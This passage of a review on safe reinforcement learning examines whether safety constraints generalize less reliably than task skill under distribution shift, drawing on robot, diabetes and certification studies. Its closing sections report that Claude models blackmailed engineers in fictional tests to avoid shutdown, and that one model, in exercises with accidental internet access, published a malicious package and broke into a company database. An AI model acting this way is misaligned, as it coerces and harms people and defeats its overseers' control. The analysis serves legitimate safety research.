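The second policy trains inside the learned model. Whenever the rule would hand control to the prior policy, the simulated episode ends, and the second policy receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior policy would still have collected. It also gets a bonus in states where the models disagree. Ending episodes early turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one, and the second policy learns to avoid triggering the rule when that brings more reward. When Wendl and colleagues removed the early endings, costs remained high on two tasks.

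They prove that, with high probability, the expected cost is within budget in every episode of learning. They also bound the total reward lost while learning, and under their assumptions the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. Some assumptions are technical, such as smooth dynamics with Gaussian noise and models whose stated uncertainty is accurate. The robot must also return to a fresh starting state after each episode. A more demanding assumption is that the prior policy stays within budget under all dynamics considered possible at the start. Someone has to establish this before the first real run, which is the subject of the next section.

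In simulation, SOOPER stayed within budget throughout training on five tasks with changed dynamics. It earned at least as much reward as any other method that stayed within budget. It also remained safe when the experimenters added random errors of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1, although the theory doesn't cover such noise.

Wendl and colleagues then let a real race car learn a task like the one in the SPiDR trials. Across five training runs, the car ended with about twice the reward of its prior policy, and its measured cost stayed within budget at every stage. In a second experiment, they trained the prior policy on about ten minutes of recorded driving instead of a simulator and got similar results. This is the best hardware evidence in this section because it covers the cost both during and after learning, but it comes from only one car and one task.

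### Continuing to train on the robot

A simpler option is to keep running a safe reinforcement learning algorithm on the real robot. Josifovski, Gu and colleagues tried this on a KUKA robot arm in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025). Their algorithm reduces cost when the cost is well above its limit, increases reward when the cost is well below it, and balances the two when the cost is near the limit.

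They also wanted the arm to keep its general skills while it adapted to its current situation. After training in randomized simulation, they measured how strongly each weight θ_i of the policy network affects its actions, and called this importance F_i. During adaptation they added the penalty

(w/2)·Σ_i F_i(θ_i − θ̃_i)²

where θ̃_i is the weight's value after simulation and w is a constant. Important weights therefore change little, and the others are free to adapt.

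In the first task, the arm used two joints to reach one of four targets and hold its position. Hitting a joint's safety limit ended the episode and incurred a cost. The policy trained in simulation hit these limits for some targets. Josifovski and colleagues then trained it on one target at a time, with 100 episodes of up to ten seconds each, and compared four ways of doing so.

- Training for reward alone made the arm faster, so it overshot the target and hit its limits. It didn't recover, with or without the penalty on changed weights.
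- Training for reward and safety reduced the cost. Without the penalty, though, the policy became specialized to its current target and did worse on the others.
- Training for both with the penalty was the only version that improved the sum of reward and negative cost across all four targets. It was slower to become safe where the original policy had been unsafe.

The second task was to position a gripper around a small box without hitting the stand under it. After 100 practice episodes with the box in one place, the success rate on the real arm rose from 20% to 60%, and the average cost fell from 0.1 per step to zero.

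These results come from five training runs. If each run had one test, the original cost would correspond to two collisions in five tests, and zero collisions in five is still compatible with a true rate of up to 45%. The results also cover only the finished policy and exclude collisions during practice, when the method has no guarantee. It may suit an arm that stops itself on contact, but a robot near people needs a stricter method.

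It may also be hard to keep a policy safe while preventing it from forgetting what it learned earlier. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) tested existing methods in three environments that change over time and found that the methods generally failed to satisfy the constraints and avoid forgetting at the same time.

### Adapting a shield instead of the policy

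In the diabetes tests, policies that had met two clinical targets on their training patient mostly missed them on new patients. Kwon and colleagues kept these policies unchanged and added a shield that adapts to each patient.

The shield relies on a network that predicts blood glucose up to two hours ahead. The network contains several learned models of how glucose changes, and its forecast is a weighted sum of their predictions. For a new patient, the software keeps the models fixed and chooses the weights that best fit the patient's recent readings. This is a least-squares calculation, so it is fast and needs no new training. The policy also doesn't have to try anything risky, because the calculation uses data from normal treatment.

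At each decision, the shield takes the insulin doses that the policy considers most likely, combines each with every meal option, and predicts the resulting blood glucose. If the forecast falls below 80 mg/dL or rises too high, the shield makes that action less likely. When current glucose is below 60 mg/dL, the shield blocks insulin and gives the patient carbohydrates. When it is between 60 and 80, the shield switches the forecasts off, because small prediction errors in that range had led to repeated, unnecessary corrections.

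Kwon and colleagues prove that if the forecast overestimates glucose by at most 10 mg/dL with probability 1 − α, a permitted action keeps glucose above the clinical limit of 70 mg/dL over the forecast period with at least that probability. But the shield only discourages actions it predicts to be unsafe, so the policy can still take them. The guarantee also covers only one decision at a time, and the policy makes about 2,000 decisions a week.

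The table gives the changes on new patients, in percentage points. The last column is the change in the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of glucose divided by its mean) for patients without a pump. An increase in this coefficient means less stable glucose.

| Algorithm | Time in range, type 1 | Time in range, type 2 with pump | Time in range, type 2 without pump | Variation, type 2 without pump |
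|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 | +4.4 |
| CPO | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 | −2.8 |
| RCPO | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 | +5.0 |
| CRPO | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 | −7.3 |
| TRPO-Lag | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 | +5.5 |
| FOCOPS | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 | −1.5 |
| CUP | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 | −3.9 |
| PCPO | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 | −0.5 |

With the shield, 14 of the 24 combinations of algorithm and diabetes type met both clinical targets on average, up from 2 without it. The largest gain brought PPO-Lag's time in range to 93% for type 2 patients with a pump.

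The shield did little for PCPO, the weakest policy, because it mostly chooses among actions that the policy already favours. A simpler shield with fixed rules could do better with PCPO, since it overrides the policy entirely. For most other policies the fixed rules did worse, and often worse than no shield. Their large insulin corrections caused low glucose, which then triggered extra meals.

For three of the algorithms, patients without a pump spent more time in range but had less stable glucose. Unstable glucose is a health risk in itself, and time in range does not measure it. Kwon and colleagues also warn that sudden events such as unannounced meals or acute stress can invalidate the forecasts.

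### Preparing to adapt

Meta-learning trains a policy on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. Safe meta-learning methods differ mainly in what they guarantee during adaptation. *A CMDP-Within-Online Framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar et al., 2023) bounds only the violation averaged over tasks, and the bound tightens as the tasks become more similar.

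Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, train a starting policy that stays within budget in every task, and their update rule guarantees that every later policy does too. This strict version may give up some reward, because the proof compares it only with the best policy for a lower budget. If the designer lets the starting policy exceed the budget slightly, the adapted policy can come closer to the true optimum, but it may violate the constraint by an amount that grows as the tasks become more varied.

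The guarantee assumes that the new task is known (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026). *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* presents a method for unknown tasks. In simulation, the method learns a good policy for each of many representative tasks, plus one policy that is safe in all of them. On the real task, it randomly chooses either the safe policy or a more rewarding one for each episode. If the safe policy has a cost of 1 and a candidate might have a cost of 5, a budget of 2 allows the candidate in a quarter of the episodes. As with earlier mixtures, the budget holds only on average over the random choices.

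Ni and Kamgarpour's method requires a policy that stays under budget by some margin in every task. The amount of real data needed grows with the inverse square of that margin, so halving the margin quadruples it. They tested the method only in a grid world. Kwon and colleagues remark that safe meta-learning in general, including 2024 work by Guan and colleagues, often needs a lot of interaction and may violate constraints during learning.

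*SafeAPT* (Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) prepares a large collection of policies in simulation and doesn't change them on the robot. It uses real trials to learn which ones are rewarding and safe, with the simulated results as a starting guess. The robot found good policies within a few minutes. The method is designed to minimize violations during the trials but doesn't rule them out.

### What each approach assumes

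| Approach | Needed before deployment | Needed afterwards | Tested on a real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring hidden parameters | A policy that is safe when it knows the environment | Enough early data, fixed conditions | No |
| SOOPER | A policy that is safe under all plausible dynamics | Resets between episodes, fixed dynamics | Race car |
| Continued training with a penalty on changed weights | A policy trained in varied simulators | Practice in which some violations are acceptable, slow change | Robot arm |
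| Diabetes shield | A reasonably good policy and an accurate predictor | Recent data that reveal the patient's traits | No |
| Ni and Kamgarpour's mixture | One policy that is safe in every task, with a margin | Repeated episodes of the same task | No |

A sudden change is a problem for every method that learns from past data. Suppose the fast-or-slow robot has slipped 50 times in 1,000 fast steps when someone waxes the floor, raising the slip probability to 12%. After 100 more fast steps and 12 more slips, its estimate from all 1,100 steps is still only 5.6%. It would plan about 35 fast steps per episode, at an expected cost of more than 4. If it used only the latest 100 steps, its estimate would typically be off by about three percentage points. Han and Feng suggest adding a detector for such changes, and Josifovski and colleagues also list automatic detection as future work.

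SOOPER's theory also assumes fixed dynamics, but its rule uses the actual cost so far in the episode. With a prior policy that always goes slow, the robot would slow down after two slips even if its model of the floor was out of date.

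## Can a policy be shown to be safe before it runs in the real system?

Most of the guarantees so far come from a training procedure, such as solving a robust CMDP or training with SPiDR. They hold only if the real dynamics are among those the designer allowed for, which simulation can't confirm. SOOPER's prior policy raises the same question because it has to be safe before the first real run. The alternative is to test a specific policy for a specific machine, using data from that machine.

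Running a policy in the real system to measure its constraint violations can cause the harm that the test is meant to detect. But many machines already run under an older policy that is known to be safe, and its records provide some evidence about a new policy that sometimes takes the same actions.

### Reweighting old data

Suppose the fast-or-slow robot works on a floor with a slip probability of 5% and has a budget of 2 slips per 100 steps. Its current policy, the baseline, goes fast with probability 0.20 at each step. A candidate replacement would go fast with probability 0.25, so it would take fast steps 0.25/0.20 = 1.25 times as often as the baseline and slow steps 0.75/0.80 = 0.9375 times as often.

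If a recorded episode begins fast, slow, fast and the robot slips on the third step, that slip counts as 1.46 slips, because the candidate would produce this sequence of actions 1.25 × 0.9375 × 1.25 = 1.46 times as often as the baseline. Averaged over many baseline episodes, the weighted cost comes to 1.25. This is the candidate's true expected cost (25 fast steps, each with a 5% chance of a slip), obtained without running the candidate.

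In general, for a baseline π and a candidate π′,

J_C(π′,p\*) = E[ Σ_t γ^t · w_t · c_t ], with w_t = Π_{i≤t} π′(a_i|s_i)/π(a_i|s_i)

where the expectation is over real episodes of the baseline. The real transition probabilities p\* affect both policies equally, so they cancel out of the weight. Nobody needs to know them, and no simulator appears in the formula. The baseline does have to take, at least occasionally, every action that the candidate might take. Records of a policy that always takes the same action in a given state can't be used to test a candidate that does anything else there.

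The weights always average 1, but they vary enormously if the two policies differ much.

| Candidate's probability of going fast | Variance of the weight after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.21 | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 3.7 |
| 0.30 | 428 |
| 0.40 | 4.9 billion |

The estimate in the last row depends almost entirely on a few extremely rare episodes, which the records probably don't contain. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) found that, in a task where a car has to climb out of a valley, a test based on plain weighting could not accept a policy that differed too much from the baseline.

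### High-confidence policy improvement

In 2015, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh introduced high-confidence policy improvement (HCPI), which uses such estimates to decide whether to deploy a policy. HCPI trains candidate policies on part of the recorded data and tests them on the rest. The candidates can include blends of the new policy and the baseline in various proportions, as *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) describes. HCPI deploys a candidate only if a high-confidence lower bound on its return clears a threshold, and otherwise keeps the baseline. For a cost budget, the test needs an upper bound on cost instead, which *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) computes with a t-test.

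A bound from a concentration inequality assumes only that the weighted costs have a known maximum, but it tends to be wide. The t-test and the bootstrap give narrower bounds that are only approximately valid, so *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) calls algorithms that use them "semi-safe". *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) uses the t-test because it performs well, but notes that the weighted returns often have heavy upper tails, which make confidence intervals hard to estimate.

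HCPI also fixes the amount of data in advance, and its error probability applies to a single test. If a designer tests 20 unsafe candidates on separate data, each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

### Dejavu

Tangri and Calliess designed their method, Dejavu (November 2026), for an unlimited series of tests. It works as follows:

1. The baseline runs on the real system, and the software stores its episodes.
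2. A candidate trains in simulation, starting from the baseline, with a penalty for choosing actions with very different probabilities. This keeps the weights close to 1. The candidate is then frozen.
3. The software weights the stored costs and computes an upper confidence bound on the candidate's real expected cost, with a small allowance for costs after the recorded episodes end.
4. If the bound is within the budget d, the candidate becomes the new baseline, and data collection starts again from nothing. If not, the baseline collects more episodes. When a candidate uses up its data allowance or looks unlikely to pass, the software rejects it and tests another on the same data.

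Checking an ordinary confidence bound after every batch and stopping at the first success would give an unsafe candidate many chances to pass by luck. Dejavu uses a bound that holds at every sample size at once, based on betting. The software bets against the claim that the candidate's expected cost is at the limit. It starts with a capital of 1, and after each episode it multiplies the capital by

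1 + λ(m − Y)

where Y is the episode's weighted cost, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, m is the budget on the same scale, and λ is a stake chosen before seeing the episode. (This λ is not a Lagrange multiplier.) Episodes that cost less than the budget increase the capital. If the true average is m or higher, no way of choosing the stakes makes money on average, and a theorem called Ville's inequality limits the chance that the capital ever reaches 1/α to at most α. The software can therefore stop as soon as it does.

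Each test gets a share of a total α, which was 0.075 in the experiments. The first test gets 0.01875, so the capital has to reach 53. If that candidate fails, the second test gets 0.0094 and the capital has to reach 107. If the second candidate also fails, the capital has to reach 320 in the third test. If the first candidate passes, the second test gets that 0.01875 plus a new share, 0.027 in total, and the capital only has to reach 37.

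The proof permits reusing the allowance after a candidate passes. If that candidate was safe, its test could not have led to the deployment of an unsafe policy, so the allowance can be used again. If it was unsafe, the series had already failed. The chance of ever deploying an unsafe candidate therefore stays below 7.5%, however many tests there are. Tangri and Calliess allow another 2.5% for the possibility that the initial policy was unsafe, which they check using real episodes from that policy.

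### What a poor simulator costs

The test uses no simulated data, so an unsafe candidate has at most probability α of passing, however bad the simulator is. But a bad simulator produces worse candidates. If it understates the cost, candidates that look safe in simulation will be close to the real budget or over it. Those just under the budget will need a lot of data to pass, and those over it will usually fail.

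Let s be the unspent budget, d minus the candidate's real cost. The number of episodes grows with the variance of the weighted cost divided by s², as described earlier, but there is also a minimum that applies even when the variance is small. On average, the test needs at least

2 · ln(1/α) · Γ/s

episodes, where Γ is the highest possible weighted cost minus the budget. In Tangri and Calliess's task with a running robot, the budget is 5 and Γ is about 267. A candidate with a real cost of 4 therefore needs at least 2,100 episodes in the first test. At 1,000 steps each, that would take the warehouse robot, with its ten steps a second, about 59 hours. Tangri and Calliess allowed 1,024 new episodes per test. For the average to be that low in the first test, the candidate's real cost has to be below about 2.9, which leaves two-fifths of the budget unused.

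### Three simulated transfers

The "real" systems in the experiments were also simulations. Tangri and Calliess used the three tasks on which they had tuned SPiDR (the running robot, the driving robot and the icy grid) and deliberately made the training simulators optimistic. For example, a move in the grid succeeded half the time in training but only 30–40% of the time in the target simulation. Each method was trained 20 times on each task.

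CPO, which learned directly in the target environment, earned the most reward but often deployed policies that exceeded the safety budget. HCPI was safe but barely improved on the initial policy. SPiDR was also safe once tuned. Dejavu kept violations within its allowance on all three tasks and earned the most reward of the safe methods. It used 8.7 to 9.6 million steps in the target environment on the two robot tasks and 0.8 million on the grid.

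Some of Dejavu's advantage over HCPI may come from better candidate policies rather than a better test, since the two methods differed in both. HCPI trained its candidates on a fifth of the target data, without a simulator, and tested them with a conservative bound. Twenty runs are also few for checking a 10% failure rate, since even no failures would be compatible with a true rate of 14%.

A more serious problem is that the proof needs a known maximum for the weights. The software caps them at about 2.72, but the proof holds only if no weight exceeds the cap, because cutting a large weight lowers the estimated cost. Uncapped weights average 1, whereas in the experiments they averaged 0.80 for the running robot, 0.92 for the driving robot and 0.98 on the grid. This implies that the cap took effect in all three, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to any of them.

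If the lost weight were unrelated to cost, the running robot's test would underestimate costs by about 20%, so a real cost of 5 would look like 4. The underestimate could be larger, because the cap affects the episodes that the candidate favours most compared with the baseline, and those may well be the faster ones, with higher costs. The good results are evidence that the method works in practice, but they don't confirm the theorem. A designer can at least monitor the average weight and distrust a pass when that average is well below 1.

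Subtracting a learned prediction of the cost, which did better in the valley task, could reduce the variance. Tangri and Calliess decided against it because it triples the range of possible values, which raises the minimum number of episodes.

### When the real system changes

Like SOOPER's theory, Dejavu's proof assumes that the dynamics stay fixed and that every episode starts from a reset, but many machines run continuously. A sudden change in the dynamics after the test also makes the stored episodes out of date. On the waxed floor from the last section, where the slip probability is 12%, the candidate that goes fast a quarter of the time has an expected cost of 3, and the old baseline has an expected cost of 2.4. Both are over budget, so going back to the baseline wouldn't fix the violation.

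The candidate must also be independent of the test data. A designer who adjusts the candidate after looking at the stored episodes and then retests it on the same episodes loses the guarantee, even if the adjustment seems harmless.

### Certifying a policy for new rooms

A home robot needs a different kind of assurance, because it will work in rooms where no baseline policy has collected data. *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren et al., 2023) adds a stage between simulation and deployment, the "Lab", whose rooms resemble the real ones.

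In the first stage, a robot learns to navigate by camera in varied simulated rooms, using one policy to reach the goal and another as a backup. The backup policy learns to predict how close the robot will come to an obstacle even if it acts as safely as possible from then on, and takes over when that distance is too small. A random input z makes the goal-seeking policy take different routes. Fine-tuning in the Lab changes only the distribution of z, from P₀ to P, and the backup policy stays active throughout.

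The guarantee is a PAC-Bayes bound, a result from learning theory about how well success in a sample carries over to new cases. With probability 1 − δ,

success in new rooms ≥ success in the N Lab rooms − √( [KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)] / 2N )

The KL divergence measures how far fine-tuning moved the distribution. Even if fine-tuning didn't move it at all, the subtracted term is 19.5 percentage points with 100 rooms and 6.6 with 1,000, at δ = 0.01. A useful guarantee therefore requires at least a few hundred rooms. Hsu and colleagues used 1,000 rooms with realistic furniture, then ran a four-legged robot three times in each of ten real locations.

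| | Guaranteed | New simulated rooms | Real rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collision, with backup policy | 70.8% | 79.4% | 86.7% |
| Reached the goal without collision, with backup policy | 70.1% | 78.6% | 76.7% |
| No collision, without backup policy | 30.4% | 36.7% | 43.3% |

The backup policy more than doubled the guaranteed share of runs without a collision, to 70.8%. That guarantee still allows collisions in up to about 29% of runs, so a designer who accepts collisions in at most 5% of runs could not approve this robot.

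The bound also doesn't cover the move from simulation to reality. The Lab rooms were simulated, because using a thousand real ones was impractical for a university group, and the bound assumes that real rooms come from the same distribution. The hardware result is consistent with that assumption but is a weak test of it. With 4 collisions in 30 trials, the true safety rate could be anywhere from about 69% to 96%, even ignoring the repeated use of the same rooms.

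### A guarantee outside its calibrated range

Singh, Happi and colleagues (2026) show in *BOKBO* what can happen when deployment no longer matches the data behind a guarantee. They worked with vision-language-action models that generate several versions of each movement by adding random noise, then execute the one that scores best. Sometimes every version is unsafe, so BOKBO lets the robot abstain. A small network predicts whether the chosen movement will press too hard on something, and the robot executes it only if the predicted risk is below a threshold.

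The software sets the threshold using decisions whose outcomes are known, choosing a level at which few executed movements were unsafe. For a 5% limit and 375 known decisions, it allows at most 17 unsafe movements. The guarantee assumes that new decisions come from the same distribution as these.

Singh and colleagues randomly split their simulated decisions into training, calibration and test sets many times, and checked how often the violation rate among executed movements stayed within 5%.

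| Test condition | Splits within the 5% limit | Median violation rate | Movements executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as calibration | 86% | 2.7% | 78% |
| New objects | 78% | 3.8% | 69% |
| Different set of tasks | 79% | 4.4% | 72% |
| More action noise | 34% | 8.7% | 84% |

Calibration covered noise levels from 0.02 to 0.20, and the last row used 0.25. At 0.25, the robot executed more movements than under the calibrated conditions, so it was less cautious when its movements were more dangerous. Safety began to decline just above the calibrated range, with a median violation rate of 5.4% at 0.21 and 6.3% at 0.22.

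A guarantee about an average allows some splits to exceed the limit, so the 86% in the first row is not in itself a failure. But the threshold rule is flawed even without a distribution shift. It counts unsafe movements as a share of all decisions, including those where the robot abstained, while the stated guarantee covers only executed movements. If the robot executes 78% of its decisions, an unsafe rate of 5% across all decisions is 6.4% among executed movements.

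The new objects and tasks weakened the guarantee much less, so a shift doesn't always break it, and it is hard to tell in advance which shifts will. When Singh and colleagues left three tasks out of the network's training, the limit held in 71% and 74% of splits for two of them but only 42% for the third, which involved a ketchup bottle.

One recommendation is to calibrate over a wider range of noise than the robot is likely to meet. Disagreement among the proposed movements did not help predict which ones were unsafe, but it correlated with the noise level at 0.98. A sudden rise in disagreement could therefore warn an operator that this kind of noise had left the calibrated range.

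## Do constraints generalize less reliably than task competence?

On the slippery floor, the fast-or-slow robot kept all its reward but exceeded its cost budget by 60%. If this is typical, designers should expect constraints to fail while the robot still seems to do its job well.

One way to test this is to run a frozen policy under shifts of increasing size x, such as a floor that gets steadily more slippery. The constraint fails at the smallest x for which the cost exceeds its budget, J_C(π,p_x) > d. Task competence fails at the smallest x for which the reward J_R(π,p_x) has lost a chosen share of its nominal value, such as a tenth. The hypothesis is that the constraint usually fails at a smaller x than task competence does.

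### Two quantities without a common scale

The comparison is uneven because only cost has a limit. Training often pushes the cost up to the limit d, so any shift that raises it breaks the constraint. Policies aren't trained down to a minimum acceptable reward, but if the robot had to earn at least 70 and earned exactly 70, any loss of reward would also count as a failure.

Percentages can also understate a loss of reward or exaggerate a rise in cost. The fast-or-slow robot earns 70, but a robot that always goes slow earns 50, so a loss of 10 is 14% of the total reward but half of what fast driving adds. Increases in cost look larger as percentages when the original cost is near zero. Sensor errors raised the cost on the Car-Run task from 0.16 to 184, a thousandfold increase, but it is more useful to know that the cost reached 37 times the budget.

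A fairer test gives cost and reward the same slack. Suppose the fast-or-slow robot trains to use only 90% of its budget, so it takes 36 fast steps at an expected cost of 1.8, and that a slip forfeits the reward for that step. The constraint still fails first, once the slip probability rises from 5% to about 5.6%, while the reward doesn't fall by a tenth until the slip probability reaches 23%. This happens because the cost consists entirely of slips, which have only a small effect on the reward.

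### Why the budget might fail first

The difference is larger when harms are rare. Suppose a delivery robot is allowed to crash on at most 5% of its trips, crashes on exactly 5%, and completes its delivery on all the others. If a shift doubles the crash rate, the robot crashes twice as often as allowed, but completed deliveries fall only from 95% to 90%. For crashes alone to halve its completed deliveries, the robot would have to crash on more than 52% of its trips, over ten times the limit. For rare and serious harms, the hypothesis therefore follows almost from arithmetic alone, unless the shift also makes deliveries fail without a crash.

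Training also corrects rare losses of reward, but it can leave rare violations uncorrected once the average cost is within budget, as with the rarely moved crates.

Some shifts, such as a speed sensor that reads low, raise both reward and cost. In these cases, the reward never falls by 10%, no matter how large the error becomes.

### Why it might not

A cautious policy can stay well below its constraint budget. The hiking quadruped Raibo used only 4% of its torque budget in simulation, so its torque cost could have risen 25-fold without a violation. On the Go1 quadruped, SPiDR lost some reward when it moved from simulation to hardware but stayed within budget. However, caution can also reduce reward. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) found that three methods trained to allow no violations often sacrificed reward during training.

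Some shifts make an agent both less competent and less safe. When Kenton and colleagues' agent failed to reach the goal in a new layout, it often ended up in the lava.

A loss of skill can also prevent constraint violations. One benchmark by Coursey and colleagues rewards a simulated cheetah for running forwards, assigns a cost to every time step above 3.21 metres per second, and then removes one of the cheetah's legs. An injured cheetah that can barely limp won't exceed that speed. If the cost had been for falling over, the same injury would probably have raised it. Coursey and colleagues let the policies keep training after each injury, so their experiments test adaptation rather than frozen policies.

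*MetaDrive* (2021), a driving simulator that generates road maps, shows that an incompetent policy can have either a low or a high cost. Two policies learned from the same recordings of human drivers, who reached their destination 97% of the time. On test maps, one policy reached its destination in 1% of episodes and had the lowest cost of the seven methods tested (1.00 per episode), presumably because it seldom got far enough to hit much. The other succeeded in 11% of episodes and had the highest cost (6.82).

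### What the experiments show

The most striking evidence that constraints generalize less reliably than task competence comes from Liu and colleagues, who found sensor errors on Car-Run that raised both the reward and the cost. But they had searched for errors with that kind of effect. When they chose errors to lower the reward, the average cost stayed within budget. The same policies therefore support either answer, depending on which effect the errors are chosen to have.

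For changed dynamics, the 2020 experiment by Mankowitz and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. Return fell as overshoot rose. Their ordinary policies averaged a return of 673 out of a possible 1,000 in the held-out settings, so they lost at most about a third of the reward on average, while their average overshoot probably exceeded the budget itself. This somewhat supports the hypothesis, but averages over many settings can't show which failure came first.

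In Han and Feng's hazard task, the domain-randomized policy earned more reward in new environments than in training, while its constraint cost was over three times the budget. This is not clear evidence that constraints generalize less reliably than task competence, because the new environments may have offered more reward. Their encoder policy also earned more reward there, with hardly any violation.

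The diabetes results provide little evidence on whether constraints generalize less reliably than task competence, because time in range and the risk index are both calculated from the same glucose readings. A reading of 250 mg/dL is outside the target range and has a risk index of about 22, so an hour at that level worsens both measures. The training signals also overlap, since Kwon and colleagues computed both reward and cost from predicted glucose. Testing the hypothesis requires a task that a policy can do well while causing harm.

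In *MetaDrive*'s driving experiments, constrained policies trained on few maps had low costs in training but high costs on new maps. Agents trained on a single map without a cost limit showed a similar gap in success rate. Training on more maps reduced both gaps, which suggests that overfitting can cause both constraint violations and task failures. However, the success experiment ended an episode at the first crash, so every crash also counted as a task failure.

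Some studies report both return and cost under a shift without comparing how fast they worsen. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* plots return against cost rate in unseen environments, and its method combines high return with low cost on every task. This shows that a policy can keep both, but the plot doesn't show which worsens first because it doesn't connect each policy's result to that policy's result in training.

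On this evidence, constraints probably generalize less reliably than task competence when a policy uses up its safety budget and a shift makes its usual behaviour riskier without making the task harder. That case is common enough to worry about. There's no good reason to expect the constraint to fail first when the policy has a generous safety margin or the shift destroys its ability to do the task.

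### Is safe behaviour harder to learn?

The arguments so far concern margins and how often harm occurs. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) propose a different reason, which is that the right safe action may depend on the task in a more complicated way than the right action does when safety is ignored.

Suppose a shelf stands between the warehouse robot and its drop-off point. If the drop-off is slightly to the left, the best safe route goes around the left end of the shelf, and if it is slightly to the right, around the right end. A robot that ignored the shelf would head in almost the same direction both times. A network trained on only a few drop-off points has to estimate where the safe route switches sides, and a route between the two runs into the shelf.

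Slutzky and colleagues make this precise for a linear system,

x_{t+1} = A·x_t + B·u_t + D·w_t

where x is the state, u the action and w a disturbance. A task is a matrix Q, which sets how heavily the reward penalizes each kind of deviation from zero. In each case the controller multiplies the state by a matrix that depends on the task. K_unsafe(Q) gives the highest expected reward, and K_safe(Q) gives the highest reward under the worst disturbances of a limited total size. The Lipschitz constant Lip(K) measures how sharply the controller can change when the task changes slightly, and a sharper mapping is generally harder to learn from examples. Under several technical conditions, they prove that

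Lip(K_safe) ≥ α³ / [‖A‖·(2 + 4‖B‖²·‖R⁻¹‖)] · Lip(K_unsafe)

Here ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector, R sets the penalty on large actions, and α, which is at most 1, measures how closely the extremes of A, B and R coincide.

If α, ‖B‖ and ‖R⁻¹‖ are all 1, the factor is 1/(6‖A‖), and the proof requires ‖A‖ to be below about 0.26. At ‖A‖ = 0.25 the factor is 0.67, which is below 1 and so doesn't establish that the safe mapping is sharper. At ‖A‖ = 0.05 it is 3.3, but such a system loses at least 95% of any deviation at every step without any control, which is true of few robots. The theorem is therefore weakest for the systems that most need a controller. In simulations of random systems, however, the estimated constant was consistently larger for the safe controller, even where the theorem's conditions didn't hold.

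They also trained networks to imitate either a teacher that took safety into account or one that ignored it. One network flew a simulated quadcopter to a target. The other was a small language model that worked in a simulated customer database, where safe behaviour included warning the user about an invalid email address.

| Agent | Teacher | Imitation error, training tasks | Imitation error, new tasks |
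|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.8 |
| Quadcopter | Avoids forbidden regions | 0.61 | 144.7 |
| Quadcopter | Prepares for disturbances | 0.71 | 194.2 |
| Language model | Ignores safety | 15.8 | 16.9 |
| Language model | Follows safety rules | 16.5 | 25.9 |

The safe teachers were much harder to imitate on new tasks. The contrast is especially clear for the language model, whose error rose by 57% with the safe teacher and 7% with the other. The quadcopter didn't generalize well even without safety, as its error rose about 75-fold.

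Imitation error doesn't directly measure constraint violations, though. An agent can differ from a safe teacher by taking a harmless detour or by cutting through a forbidden region. Slutzky and colleagues chose this measure because safety requirements change the attainable reward, so comparing rewards would be misleading. Their experiments also change the task rather than the dynamics, and compare two agents with different teachers. The paper gives a plausible reason why safety might generalize worse, but it doesn't show a single policy exceeding its cost budget while maintaining its reward.

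### The dispute about capable AI systems

A similar disagreement concerns AI systems in general. Nate Soares argued in 2022 that their capabilities will at some point generalize far beyond the training environment, and that their alignment (roughly, whether they act as people intend) will not. Beren Millidge argued in 2024 that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the argument, reaches a mostly pessimistic conclusion and traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy the systems will have and how closely people will supervise them.

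Experiments on language models suggest that whether constraints generalize less reliably than task competence depends heavily on the training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied why some of Anthropic's Claude models had blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. The models were able to act on their own with tools in these tests, but almost all the relevant safety training had consisted of chats without tools.

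Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in dilemmas very similar to the test lowered the misconduct rate only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also contained good ethical reasoning lowered it to about 3%. Training on conversations in which the model advises a user about the user's own dilemma worked as well as training on near-copies of the test, used 1/28 of the data, and gave better results on a broader audit.

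OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that extra training on documents about aligned AI affected behaviour in tests close to those documents, but not in more realistic ones. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) found that identical alignment training can lead to different values, depending on which description of intended behaviour a model was trained on beforehand. These experiments concern only alignment, so they don't show whether capabilities would have generalized further. Predicting such effects is still a research problem. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic increasingly needs methods for looking inside its models, partly to predict how training will shape their alignment.

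*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes incidents that come closer, because the models clearly remained competent after the shift. In four security exercises, Claude models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. It then entered a security company's database with credentials leaked by one of those systems.

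### Does the analogy with cost budgets hold?

In one respect, these incidents fit the framework of constraints well. Breaking into a computer is harmless in simulation but harmful when the computer is real, so the same behaviour has a new cost, as it does when a robot drives through a newly marked pedestrian lane. There was also a tempting policy, since each exercise asked the model to retrieve hidden information and attacking outside systems looked like a way to get it. Anthropic had seen no sign of misconduct this severe in its tests before release.

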